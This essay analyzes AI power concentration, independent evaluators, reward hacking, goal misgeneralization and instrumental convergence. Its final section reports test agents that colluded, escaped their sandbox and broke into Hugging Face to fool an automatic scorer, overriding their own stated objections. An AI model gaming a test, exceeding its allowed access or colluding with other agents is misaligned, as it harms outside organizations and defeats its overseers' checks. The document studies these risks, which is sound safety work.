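Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, although it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

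Independence is probably the weakest of the four. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. It also mentions a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

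OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The terms below come from thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by scores) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
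| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to Slack, where the staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, which presumably discourages employees from reporting anything awkward.

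OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and can get formal statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI provides such a statement or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to provide a statement, Apollo can reveal that. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

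OpenAI's answer is partly fair, because the practice is new and Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators also needs permission to publish. But Altman promised "employee-like access", and a new employee could normally read Slack. More importantly, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None focuses on the risk of a coup either. Apollo looks for models that work against their developer's intentions, so it might not count a loyalty that an executive installed on purpose, though the training records it receives could contain signs of one.

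Employees are the other obvious source of information. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any company secrets. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

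The public can't tell who is right, because the relevant evidence is confidential. This is a problem for the third premise even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the remaining employees may keep quiet just in case, and outsiders will then learn less.

Embedded evaluators can still find facts that a company might have preferred not to publicize. Anthropic separately gave METR access to internal data and staff interviews for a study of its pace of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came out while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic redacted a lot, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that other companies could learn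 from the missing details how to speed up. That is a good reason for secrecy, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

A law could require what the companies now offer voluntarily. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every leading developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments help set standards for evaluators. Amodei's November essay goes further by including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. These are allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over documents, and an evaluator invited by the company can't.

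### One company, several, a state or an alliance

Dividing the capability among several holders increases the chance that someone tries to abuse it, but it also lets the others resist. Suppose, as before, that each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of trying to seize power. If a sole holder who tries always succeeds, the risk over 20 years is 33 percent. With five equal holders, the chance that at least one tries is 87 percent, but if only one attempt in ten succeeds, the overall risk drops to 18 percent. If more than about one in five succeeds, five holders are more dangerous than one.

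A single company would have only one set of weights to guard and nobody to race against. Its board could dismiss its chief executive and its staff could resign, though both checks weaken as AI takes over the staff's work. The company would have no army, so a government could shut it down, at least until the government can't function without the company's systems.

When several companies are building advanced AI, roughly as now, they can expose each other's failures and offer customers an alternative, but they also push each other to hurry. Amodei thinks competition can encourage caution too, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The embedded evaluators are a fair test of this theory. OpenAI copied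 the promise almost immediately, and two months later delivered a narrower version of it.

A democratic government has courts, elections and the legal power to inspect. But it already commands the army and the police, so a president with exclusive access to the best AI would need much less additional power than a company's chief executive to become a dictator. The national project that Aschenbrenner expects would put the model weights, the secrets and the soldiers under one person's control. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting an attack, because rival states would fear either the AI itself, if it were out of control, or whoever controlled it.

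In an alliance, the members could watch each other. This works best if each has inspectors on site and controls something the others need, such as chip factories or electricity. If one country hosts all the data centers and the others hold seats on a committee, the committee may have little power in a crisis.

### Should democracies try to stay ahead?

Amodei made the best-known proposal for an alliance in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He feared that authoritarian governments with powerful AI could dominate other countries and suppress their own people. Under his proposal, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. He hoped that even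 a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage for democracy.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the plan assumes the winner can control what it builds. The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody can control the AI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it, however good the coalition's intentions are. Tegmark wants countries to ban systems they can't show to be controllable and to build narrower tools for medicine and science.

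Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement between the two. Suppose the only good outcome is that the coalition gets there first and keeps control. Without racing, it has a 50 percent chance of being first and an 80 percent chance of then keeping control, so the chance of a good outcome is 40 percent. If racing raises the chance of being first to 80 percent but lowers the chance of keeping control to 60 percent, the chance of a good outcome rises to 48 percent, and racing is worthwhile. If racing instead lowers the chance of keeping control to 40 percent, the chance of a good outcome falls to 32 percent, and the coalition should not race. Tegmark thinks anyone who builds such systems soon has a very low chance of keeping control, in which case being first would do almost no good.

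Amodei's best reply is that a coalition can gain a lead by holding its rivals back, for example with export controls on chips, and then use that lead to be careful. He moved in this direction in 2026, when he called for slowing frontier AI development and coordinating with China on safety, though he still rejected a pause and insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that he considers an agreement with authoritarian governments considerably harder than one among companies in democracies. If those governments won't agree to stop, a democracy that stops alone may only leave them to take the risk instead.

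Tegmark can answer that a rival who expects military domination will try harder, steal more and skip more tests, so the lead will be shorter than planned. Leads have already been short. DeepSeek, for example, matched a leading Claude model on one index within about three months. He can also point out that an agreement doesn't require trusting anyone's good nature, because authoritarian rulers want to stay in power, and a system they can't control threatens them as much as it threatens a parliament.

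Tegmark seems right that a lead has little value without control, and a coalition of democracies doesn't gain control by being democratic. But his argument that racing is clearly pointless depends on the chance of control being low, and nobody knows that chance well enough to settle the question. Amodei's argument depends on a government being willing to slow down when it is ahead, even with a frightened public and an ambitious rival. The companies' record on slowing down isn't encouraging so far.

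### Giving everyone a copy

People who trust no company or government to control advanced AI may prefer that models be released openly. If anyone can download a capable model, no company can cut off its critics' access and no government has a monopoly. Journalists and opposition parties get the same help with their research as the ministry they are investigating. Independent researchers can study the weights for signs of a hidden loyalty without asking permission. In 2015, OpenAI's founders made a similar case for sharing AI widely, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to depending on a few companies also supports it.

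This is a serious argument, especially when the holders' promises are weak. But equal access to a model doesn't make people equally powerful. A citizen with a graphics card might run one copy, while a government with several data centers might run a million. Open models have also lagged the best closed ones by several months, so they would be more useful against a slow accumulation of power than against a coup that takes a week.

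The drawback of giving more people the model is the risk from the outsiders discussed earlier. Having more holders can reduce the risk of a coup because the others can resist an attempt to rule them. It does much less against someone who releases a virus, since a million other people with the same model can't undo the release. So wide distribution is a much better idea for a model that can write campaign leaflets and audit government budgets than for one that can give a trained biologist substantial help causing a pandemic, though a sufficiently general model may do both.

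Davidson and colleagues propose sharing capabilities with several independent parties, which is a possible compromise. A few dozen institutions, such as legislatures, courts, auditors and rival companies, could have access to the strongest models without the weights becoming public. Most of them could use the developer's service. But the developer could switch that service off at the start of a coup, so at least one other institution would need its own copy of the weights, stored at a separate site that is as secure as the developer's.

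## What remains if nobody misuses the system

Suppose the plan's first three premises hold: bad operators could cause a catastrophe, but nobody steals the weights, no dangerous customer gets past the screening, and the people in charge are thoroughly decent. The plan then depends entirely on its fourth premise, that the system will do what those people mean.

People debating who should have AI often skip this premise. In 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI and promised to share its work with everyone, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else,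 which might fall into Dr. Evil's hands or go "off the rails" on its own.

Replying in *Should AI Be Open?*, the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander complained that both sides kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil did use one, he wrote, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have worked out how to control it. The joke overstates his point, since an obedient superintelligence could do terrible things for Dr. Evil. But Alexander is right that people who ask who will use a system are assuming that somebody can control it.

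Alexander suggested forgetting Dr. Evil and imagining a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody any harm, but he doesn't worry about control and wants to finish first. He will win any fair race because he skips years of testing. If Dr. Good publishes his results along the way, Dr. Amoral can download them. Alexander therefore wanted to keep powerful AI closed, much as the plan does, but he was worried about careless developers rather than malicious ones.

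If we grant the first three premises, Dr. Amoral is out of the race and Dr. Good has all the time he wants, which is a real advantage of the plan. Whether that time is enough depends on what can go wrong for a careful builder and whether his tests would reveal it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same worry in 1960, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that if people start a machine they can't effectively interfere with afterwards, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He also warned that a fast machine may do damage before its slower human supervisors react. His argument doesn't assume that anyone has bad intentions or that the machine is hostile to people.

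Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the most pessimistic position in their 2025 book. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they compare training an AI to growing a plant, because a gardener can supply water and sunlight without understanding DNA. They think developers will almost certainly fail to give a superhuman system drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training. If they are right, confining such a system to a few careful developers would accomplish nothing unless those developers also declined to build it. (Tegmark's doubts about the race between democracies and their rivals rest on a similar view.)

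### From a wish to a score

A well-meaning developer still has a problem, because nobody can write down everything they want. When the wholesaler's honest director asked for lower costs, she didn't mention the law, the suppliers or the night shift. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, point out that economists have long known about the same problem in contracts, which never cover every situation. But a court can fill in a contract's gaps later.

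Training requires a huge number of scores, so developers use a proxy, such as how many tests a program passes or how often raters prefer one answer to another.

Training then favors whatever raises the proxy, including methods the developer never thought of. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. A robot that was meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the program that scored it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them without becoming more accurate.

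A system can behave this way without intending to cheat. The program steering the boat had no information that its designers wanted it to race. The designers were responsible people, but that did not prevent the behavior.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy can work well for a while and then fail badly. Suppose a town has 10 units of water to divide between farms (*a*) and households (*b*), and the true value of a division is ln *a* + ln *b*. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit a group receives adds less value than the one before, and leaving either group with almost no water is disastrous. The town lets an AI system decide the division and scores it only on the harvest, so the proxy is ln *a*.

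| Farms, households | Proxy (ln *a*) | True value (ln *a* + ln *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5, 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

If the farms start with 1 unit of water, the proxy and the true value rise together until the water is evenly divided. Anyone who saw only this part would conclude that the harvest was an excellent measure. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, gently at first and then very steeply. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.10 and lowers the true value by 4.50. However little water the households get, the proxy can never exceed 2.303, but the true value has no lower limit.

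Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. They assume that people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, that resources are limited, and that the proxy rewards increases in some attributes but leaves out at least one. They also assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns and always takes resources to increase. The last assumption is that the proxy never changes while the system keeps improving its score toward the best one possible.

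If even one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system will eventually push the world's value below any given level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the designer included and whichever optimization method the system uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only two of them. Whichever two they choose, users and the company together eventually end up worse off than at the start.

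The conditions also show how to avoid the result. If the town guaranteed households at least 1 unit of water, moving away from an even division could not bring the true value below 2.20. A careful developer would set many fixed limits like this, but it can set them only for the things it remembers to list, and the original problem was that the list is incomplete.

### Which proxies are safe to pursue

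Perhaps a patient developer could find a proxy without this flaw. Skalse and colleagues asked what properties such a proxy would need. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such pair exists, a system can never make things worse by improving its score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, and it must either clean a room or leave it alone, this proxy is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't increase its reward by making the house dirtier overall. If the owner rewards only the attic, however, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning just the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

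Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can choose at random whether to clean. Cleaning the attic half of the time scores 0.5 on average and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, but the owner gets 0.5 from the first and 1 from the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a system can choose among all probabilistic behaviors, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every behavior the same value. Considering only behavior that already scores well on the proxy doesn't help.

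Useful unhackable proxies exist when a system has only a finite list of possible behaviors, subject to a small technical condition that the original theorem lacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition and also considers a system that has the right reward but an imperfect model of the world, and so may prefer a worse plan to a better one. Even a finite list of behaviors gives no guarantee against this kind of error. Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps, because mistaken predictions then have less time to accumulate.

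A proxy that is hackable under these theorems won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of an unhackable proxy is arguably too strict. It counts the possibility that a robot could solve climate change while earning nothing for washing dishes, even though a robot learning to wash dishes wouldn't discover how to do that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive". In one set of experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe, researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. The theorems mostly mean that a developer can't check a proxy once and be guaranteed that any amount of optimization will be harmless.

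Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the harm would be catastrophic. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. In their example, a software agent manages an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The risk of a huge blackout comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would hardly get a single change accepted.

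They then prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the designer would have to supply to make such an objective safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to single out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the agent can't reach the first ones. For a coding agent, they imagine terabytes multiplied by millions or billions, which is more than anyone could provide.

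That figure depends on a pessimistic assumption. In the basic theorem, an agent cannot infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other, so one that learned that people dislike blackouts in Ohio could not conclude that they dislike blackouts in Texas. Marklund and colleagues also consider agents that generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the figure may remain enormous even then, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. Models trained on a vast amount of human writing seem to generalize about human preferences fairly well, so I would not take the bound as a forecast for them.

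Their more practical finding is that limiting capability helps. Given even a little information about people's preferences, some proxy will do better than no optimization, provided the optimization is gentle enough. In the town's case, that would mean moving a few units of water to the farms and then stopping. Developers do something similar when they keep a model close to its earlier version during training or end training early.

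### When the score is right and the goal is still wrong

A system may fail to pursue even the proxy its developer trained it on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran straight past it to the end.

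The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it hadn't become worse at the game, but it behaved as if its goal had been to move right all along. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The designers had made no mistake in the scoring, because going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same points throughout training.

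In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way. Its training had not settled whether color or shape mattered.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model. The training rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by position. Every training example was factually and logically correct, so checking the data for errors would have found none.

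More varied training often helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Other habits take more variety to remove. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on that location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

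This is encouraging for Dr. Good, who has time to vary the training. But the researchers knew which coincidence they had to break, and a developer of a general-purpose system doesn't have a list of them. One coincidence is especially difficult to break, because "do what they want" and "do what they will approve of" earn the same score as long as people can check the system's work. The two goals lead to different behavior only where people can't tell good work from bad, and there people can't easily produce correct scores to train on.

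Yudkowsky and Soares explain the problem through evolution. Natural selection led people to seek energy-rich food by making them like sweet tastes. Once people controlled their environment, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded in training for human approval might find, once it had more power, that drugging people was the most reliable way to get expressions of happiness. The analogy shows that such a result is possible. It gives weaker support to the claim that such a result would "almost certainly" occur, because evolution couldn't plan, run safety tests or change its method to avoid a problem it foresaw. Developers can do all three, at least while their tests resemble the situations that matter.

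### Why a wrong goal could become a catastrophe

An agent that runs past a coin harms nobody. The usual argument that a more capable system could cause a catastrophe, which goes back to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that power is useful for almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarize it as follows. A system will usually achieve its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it has more resources and nobody can interfere. If it is capable enough to take control from humanity, it has a strong reason to try, because doing so would protect its goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

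Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to one possible outcome, or right, which leads to nine. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten outcomes, turning right is best 90 percent of the time. Being switched off is like turning left, since it leaves only one outcome, while holding resources keeps many outcomes within reach. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that optimal behavior tends toward power in most environments of a certain mathematical kind and for most reward functions. They add that nobody has rigorously shown that this makes slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of most trained ones.

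The argument does not assume that an AI would be hostile to people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people generally wish orangutans well but destroy their habitat anyway because they want the land.

People fix most errors in technology after seeing them, but they might not be able to fix this one. Goal misgeneralization stays hidden until the situation changes, and the most important change may be when the system acquires real power. The system may also act too fast for people to intervene, as Wiener warned. Alexander adds that a powerful system might resist being repaired. He imagines aliens announcing that they created humanity and mistakenly left out a gene that would make people eat their own children. People would understand what the aliens had intended, but they still wouldn't want the gene.

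Alexander thinks a lot depends on how fast AI improves. If it moves slowly past human ability, people can adjust many roughly equal systems along the way. If it goes from the level of a cow to superhuman within a month, developers will learn little about the final version from testing the cow-level one. He argued that the second case was plausible. Since then, AI has improved very fast but over many versions, which has given developers repeated chances to find and correct errors. This doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

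### A tool without wants

Andreessen rejects the whole argument. In his essay for a16z, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He says living things have motives because billions of years of evolution made them compete to survive, and that code has no such history. He also asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would prove it false.

The CoinRun agent ran competently to the wrong place, though it isn't alive either and presumably doesn't want anything the way a person does. Langosco and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when the pursuit of some reward explains its behavior better than an undirected policy does. Researchers can test this definition, and it doesn't require the agent to have feelings. Anyone who dislikes the word "goal" can describe the same danger as a program that reliably produces an outcome nobody asked for and works around obstacles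 to it.

Andreessen's view fits many useful systems. A program that translates a letter and then stops has no ongoing task that more power would help with. His view fits much less well with agents that plan and act over long periods, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that there are strong incentives to build them.

His demand for a test is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. They say we can be sure a strong chess program will beat any human even though we can't predict its moves, and that a superintelligence would similarly defeat humanity by means nobody can predict. But a chess program's goal is known, and people have watched such programs win many times. Experiments have shown that trained systems can acquire the wrong goal, but not that a superhuman system would have one that leads it to fight humanity. By the time anyone could observe this directly, it might be too late to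 use the result.

### Whether extreme power is worth the trouble

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin accepts that a system could have a goal but doubts that seizing enormous power would help achieve it. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's account, he compares extreme power with the moderate amount that a system could get without a fight. The extra benefit may be small, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. They add, in support of his argument, that working directly on the task may be more effective than first acquiring the means to do everything.

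The strength of this argument depends a lot on the kind of goal the system has. Suppose a system has one job to finish and a 95 percent chance of finishing it by ordinary means. Complete control of its surroundings would raise that chance to 99 percent, but if it tries to take control and fails, people will shut it down and the job will never get done. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 96 percent. Now suppose a system tries to produce as much of something as possible, and could produce 1,000 times as much if it controlled everything. If it chooses by average result alone, trying to take control is worthwhile when the chance of success is just above 0.1 percent.

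In a similar reply, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say they expect commercial pressure to favor open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space. They also argue that a sufficiently superior system could disempower humanity without giving up much. They say it could accumulate power while working directly on its task, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in less urgent ways.

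Sharadin's objection holds well for systems with limited goals that people could probably stop, but it offers little reassurance about a system with an unlimited goal that nobody could stop. A careful developer can therefore give systems deadlines, budgets and definite end points. The developer would still have to find out whether the goal the system actually learned included those limits, since "finish this and stop" might generalize no better than "get the coin".

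### Habits instead of goals

Some researchers doubt that training gives a system a well-defined goal. They think it produces many competing habits, each triggered by particular situations. People are partly like this. Someone who likes money, chocolate and their children doesn't combine them into a single quantity and maximize it. A system made of such habits might never pursue anything far enough to need control of the world.

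The experiments that support goal misgeneralization fit this view fairly well. The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right looks more like a habit than a goal. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated how well things were going had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to identify a single goal for such an agent.

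Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful for difficult tasks that training will tend to produce it, even when the training method doesn't explicitly aim for it. A system that can plan can notice that power would help it achieve its goals. Training also keeps habits because they are useful, and some of these may involve acquiring things.

Langosco and colleagues saw a small case of this in a game where an agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had no grand plan, and collecting more keys than it could use only wasted time.

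I think the objection describes simple systems fairly well, and perhaps also present language models in ordinary conversation. It becomes less convincing as developers train systems to finish long projects, because a system whose habits keep interrupting one another will finish few of them, and training will change whatever prevents it from finishing.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that people should worry even if the argument about power is wrong. They compare the situation to learning that vastly superior aliens will soon arrive with unknown goals. Humans need rather specific conditions to flourish, so most goals that ignored those conditions would turn out badly for them. The comparison seems a little unfair to developers, who make the system, train it on human writing and can examine it before deploying it. It would be fair for a system that acted on a large scale before anyone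 had examined it much.

### Correcting a system as it works

People mostly give today's AI systems instructions in ordinary language, rather than one fixed formula to pursue forever. The systems usually interpret these instructions sensibly, and if the result is wrong, people give new ones. A town that noticed its households running out of water would change the instruction.

In the second part of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something like this can work if a human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or turn the system off. If each new proxy rewards the things that matter most at that moment, every step can be an improvement. Suppose the farms have 2 units of water and the households 8, for a true value of 2.77. More water for the farms would raise that value, so the town rewards the harvest. If the town checks after every unit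 moved, it will see the division reach 5 and 5 (3.22), or at worst 6 and 4 (3.18), and switch to rewarding the households.

The proof depends on several conditions. The system must not waste resources, meaning that it takes water from households only to give it to farms. Without this condition, the only choice safe in the worst case is to turn the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. If it moved 7.99 units before anyone checked, the true value would already be −2.30. Finally, it must not hinder the people who adjust it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution depends on this last condition.

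The argument about power gives reason to doubt that last condition. A system that cares only about the harvest has a reason to keep the town from changing its instructions, but a system that tries to do whatever its operator currently wants does not, because a new instruction changes what counts as success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this *dynamic* alignment, as opposed to *static* alignment with whatever the operator wanted at one particular time. Dynamic alignment is better for correcting mistakes. But developers also have to produce it by training, with raters and scores, so a system might learn to follow instructions only in circumstances where its training checked that it did.

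The conditions hold fairly well for a chat assistant, or for a programming tool whose work someone reads before it takes effect. An error affects one answer or one piece of code, and the user can reject it. The conditions hold less well for an agent that runs for days, and even less well for thousands of agents doing work that their operators can't judge. If a system works 100 times as fast as a person, it does two and a half weeks of a person's work between hourly checks. If it also helps to train its successor, a mistaken goal may spread to the successor before anyone examines the work.

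The best argument for relying on misuse prevention is that a developer without rivals or thieves can check the system often, limit its tasks and change it slowly. But these precautions take time every day and make the system less useful, and a developer who believes that trustworthy operators are enough has no reason to take them.

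## What developers' own systems have done without a malicious operator

The boat that went in circles and the agent that ran past the coin did no harm outside their video games. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AISI each reported that AI agents in their tests had attacked real organizations or people without being asked to. The plan would leave operators like these in charge, so the cases are a fairly direct test of its fourth premise, that a system will do what such operators mean.

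### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most thoroughly investigated case began as a test of hacking skill, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To learn how dangerous several of its models were, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. Each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden item of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Over the following days they also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

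Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had therefore already restricted access to the model that did most of the damage about as tightly as a developer can.

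Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags by cheating. But they had read the published description of the test and expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had attacked the software in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, they seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

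OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts agree on the more important point, that the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. They also agree that impossible tasks made things worse. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task can raise its score only by cheating, unless the scorer gives credit for stopping.

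The agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, and in much of their written reasoning they described the attack as unethical or outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand still joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to help other agents and to a belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful. One agent reasoned that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorization. Some agents refused, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

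A Hugging Face employee who helped write his company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the evidence about motive. The reasoning that investigators later read fits much less well with the article's suggestion that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating.

The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI agreed its scope in advance and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing beyond what they note. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Because the transcripts were extremely long and there were about 1,300 of them, the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and sometimes described malicious behavior too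 charitably. The overall findings don't depend on any one transcript, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

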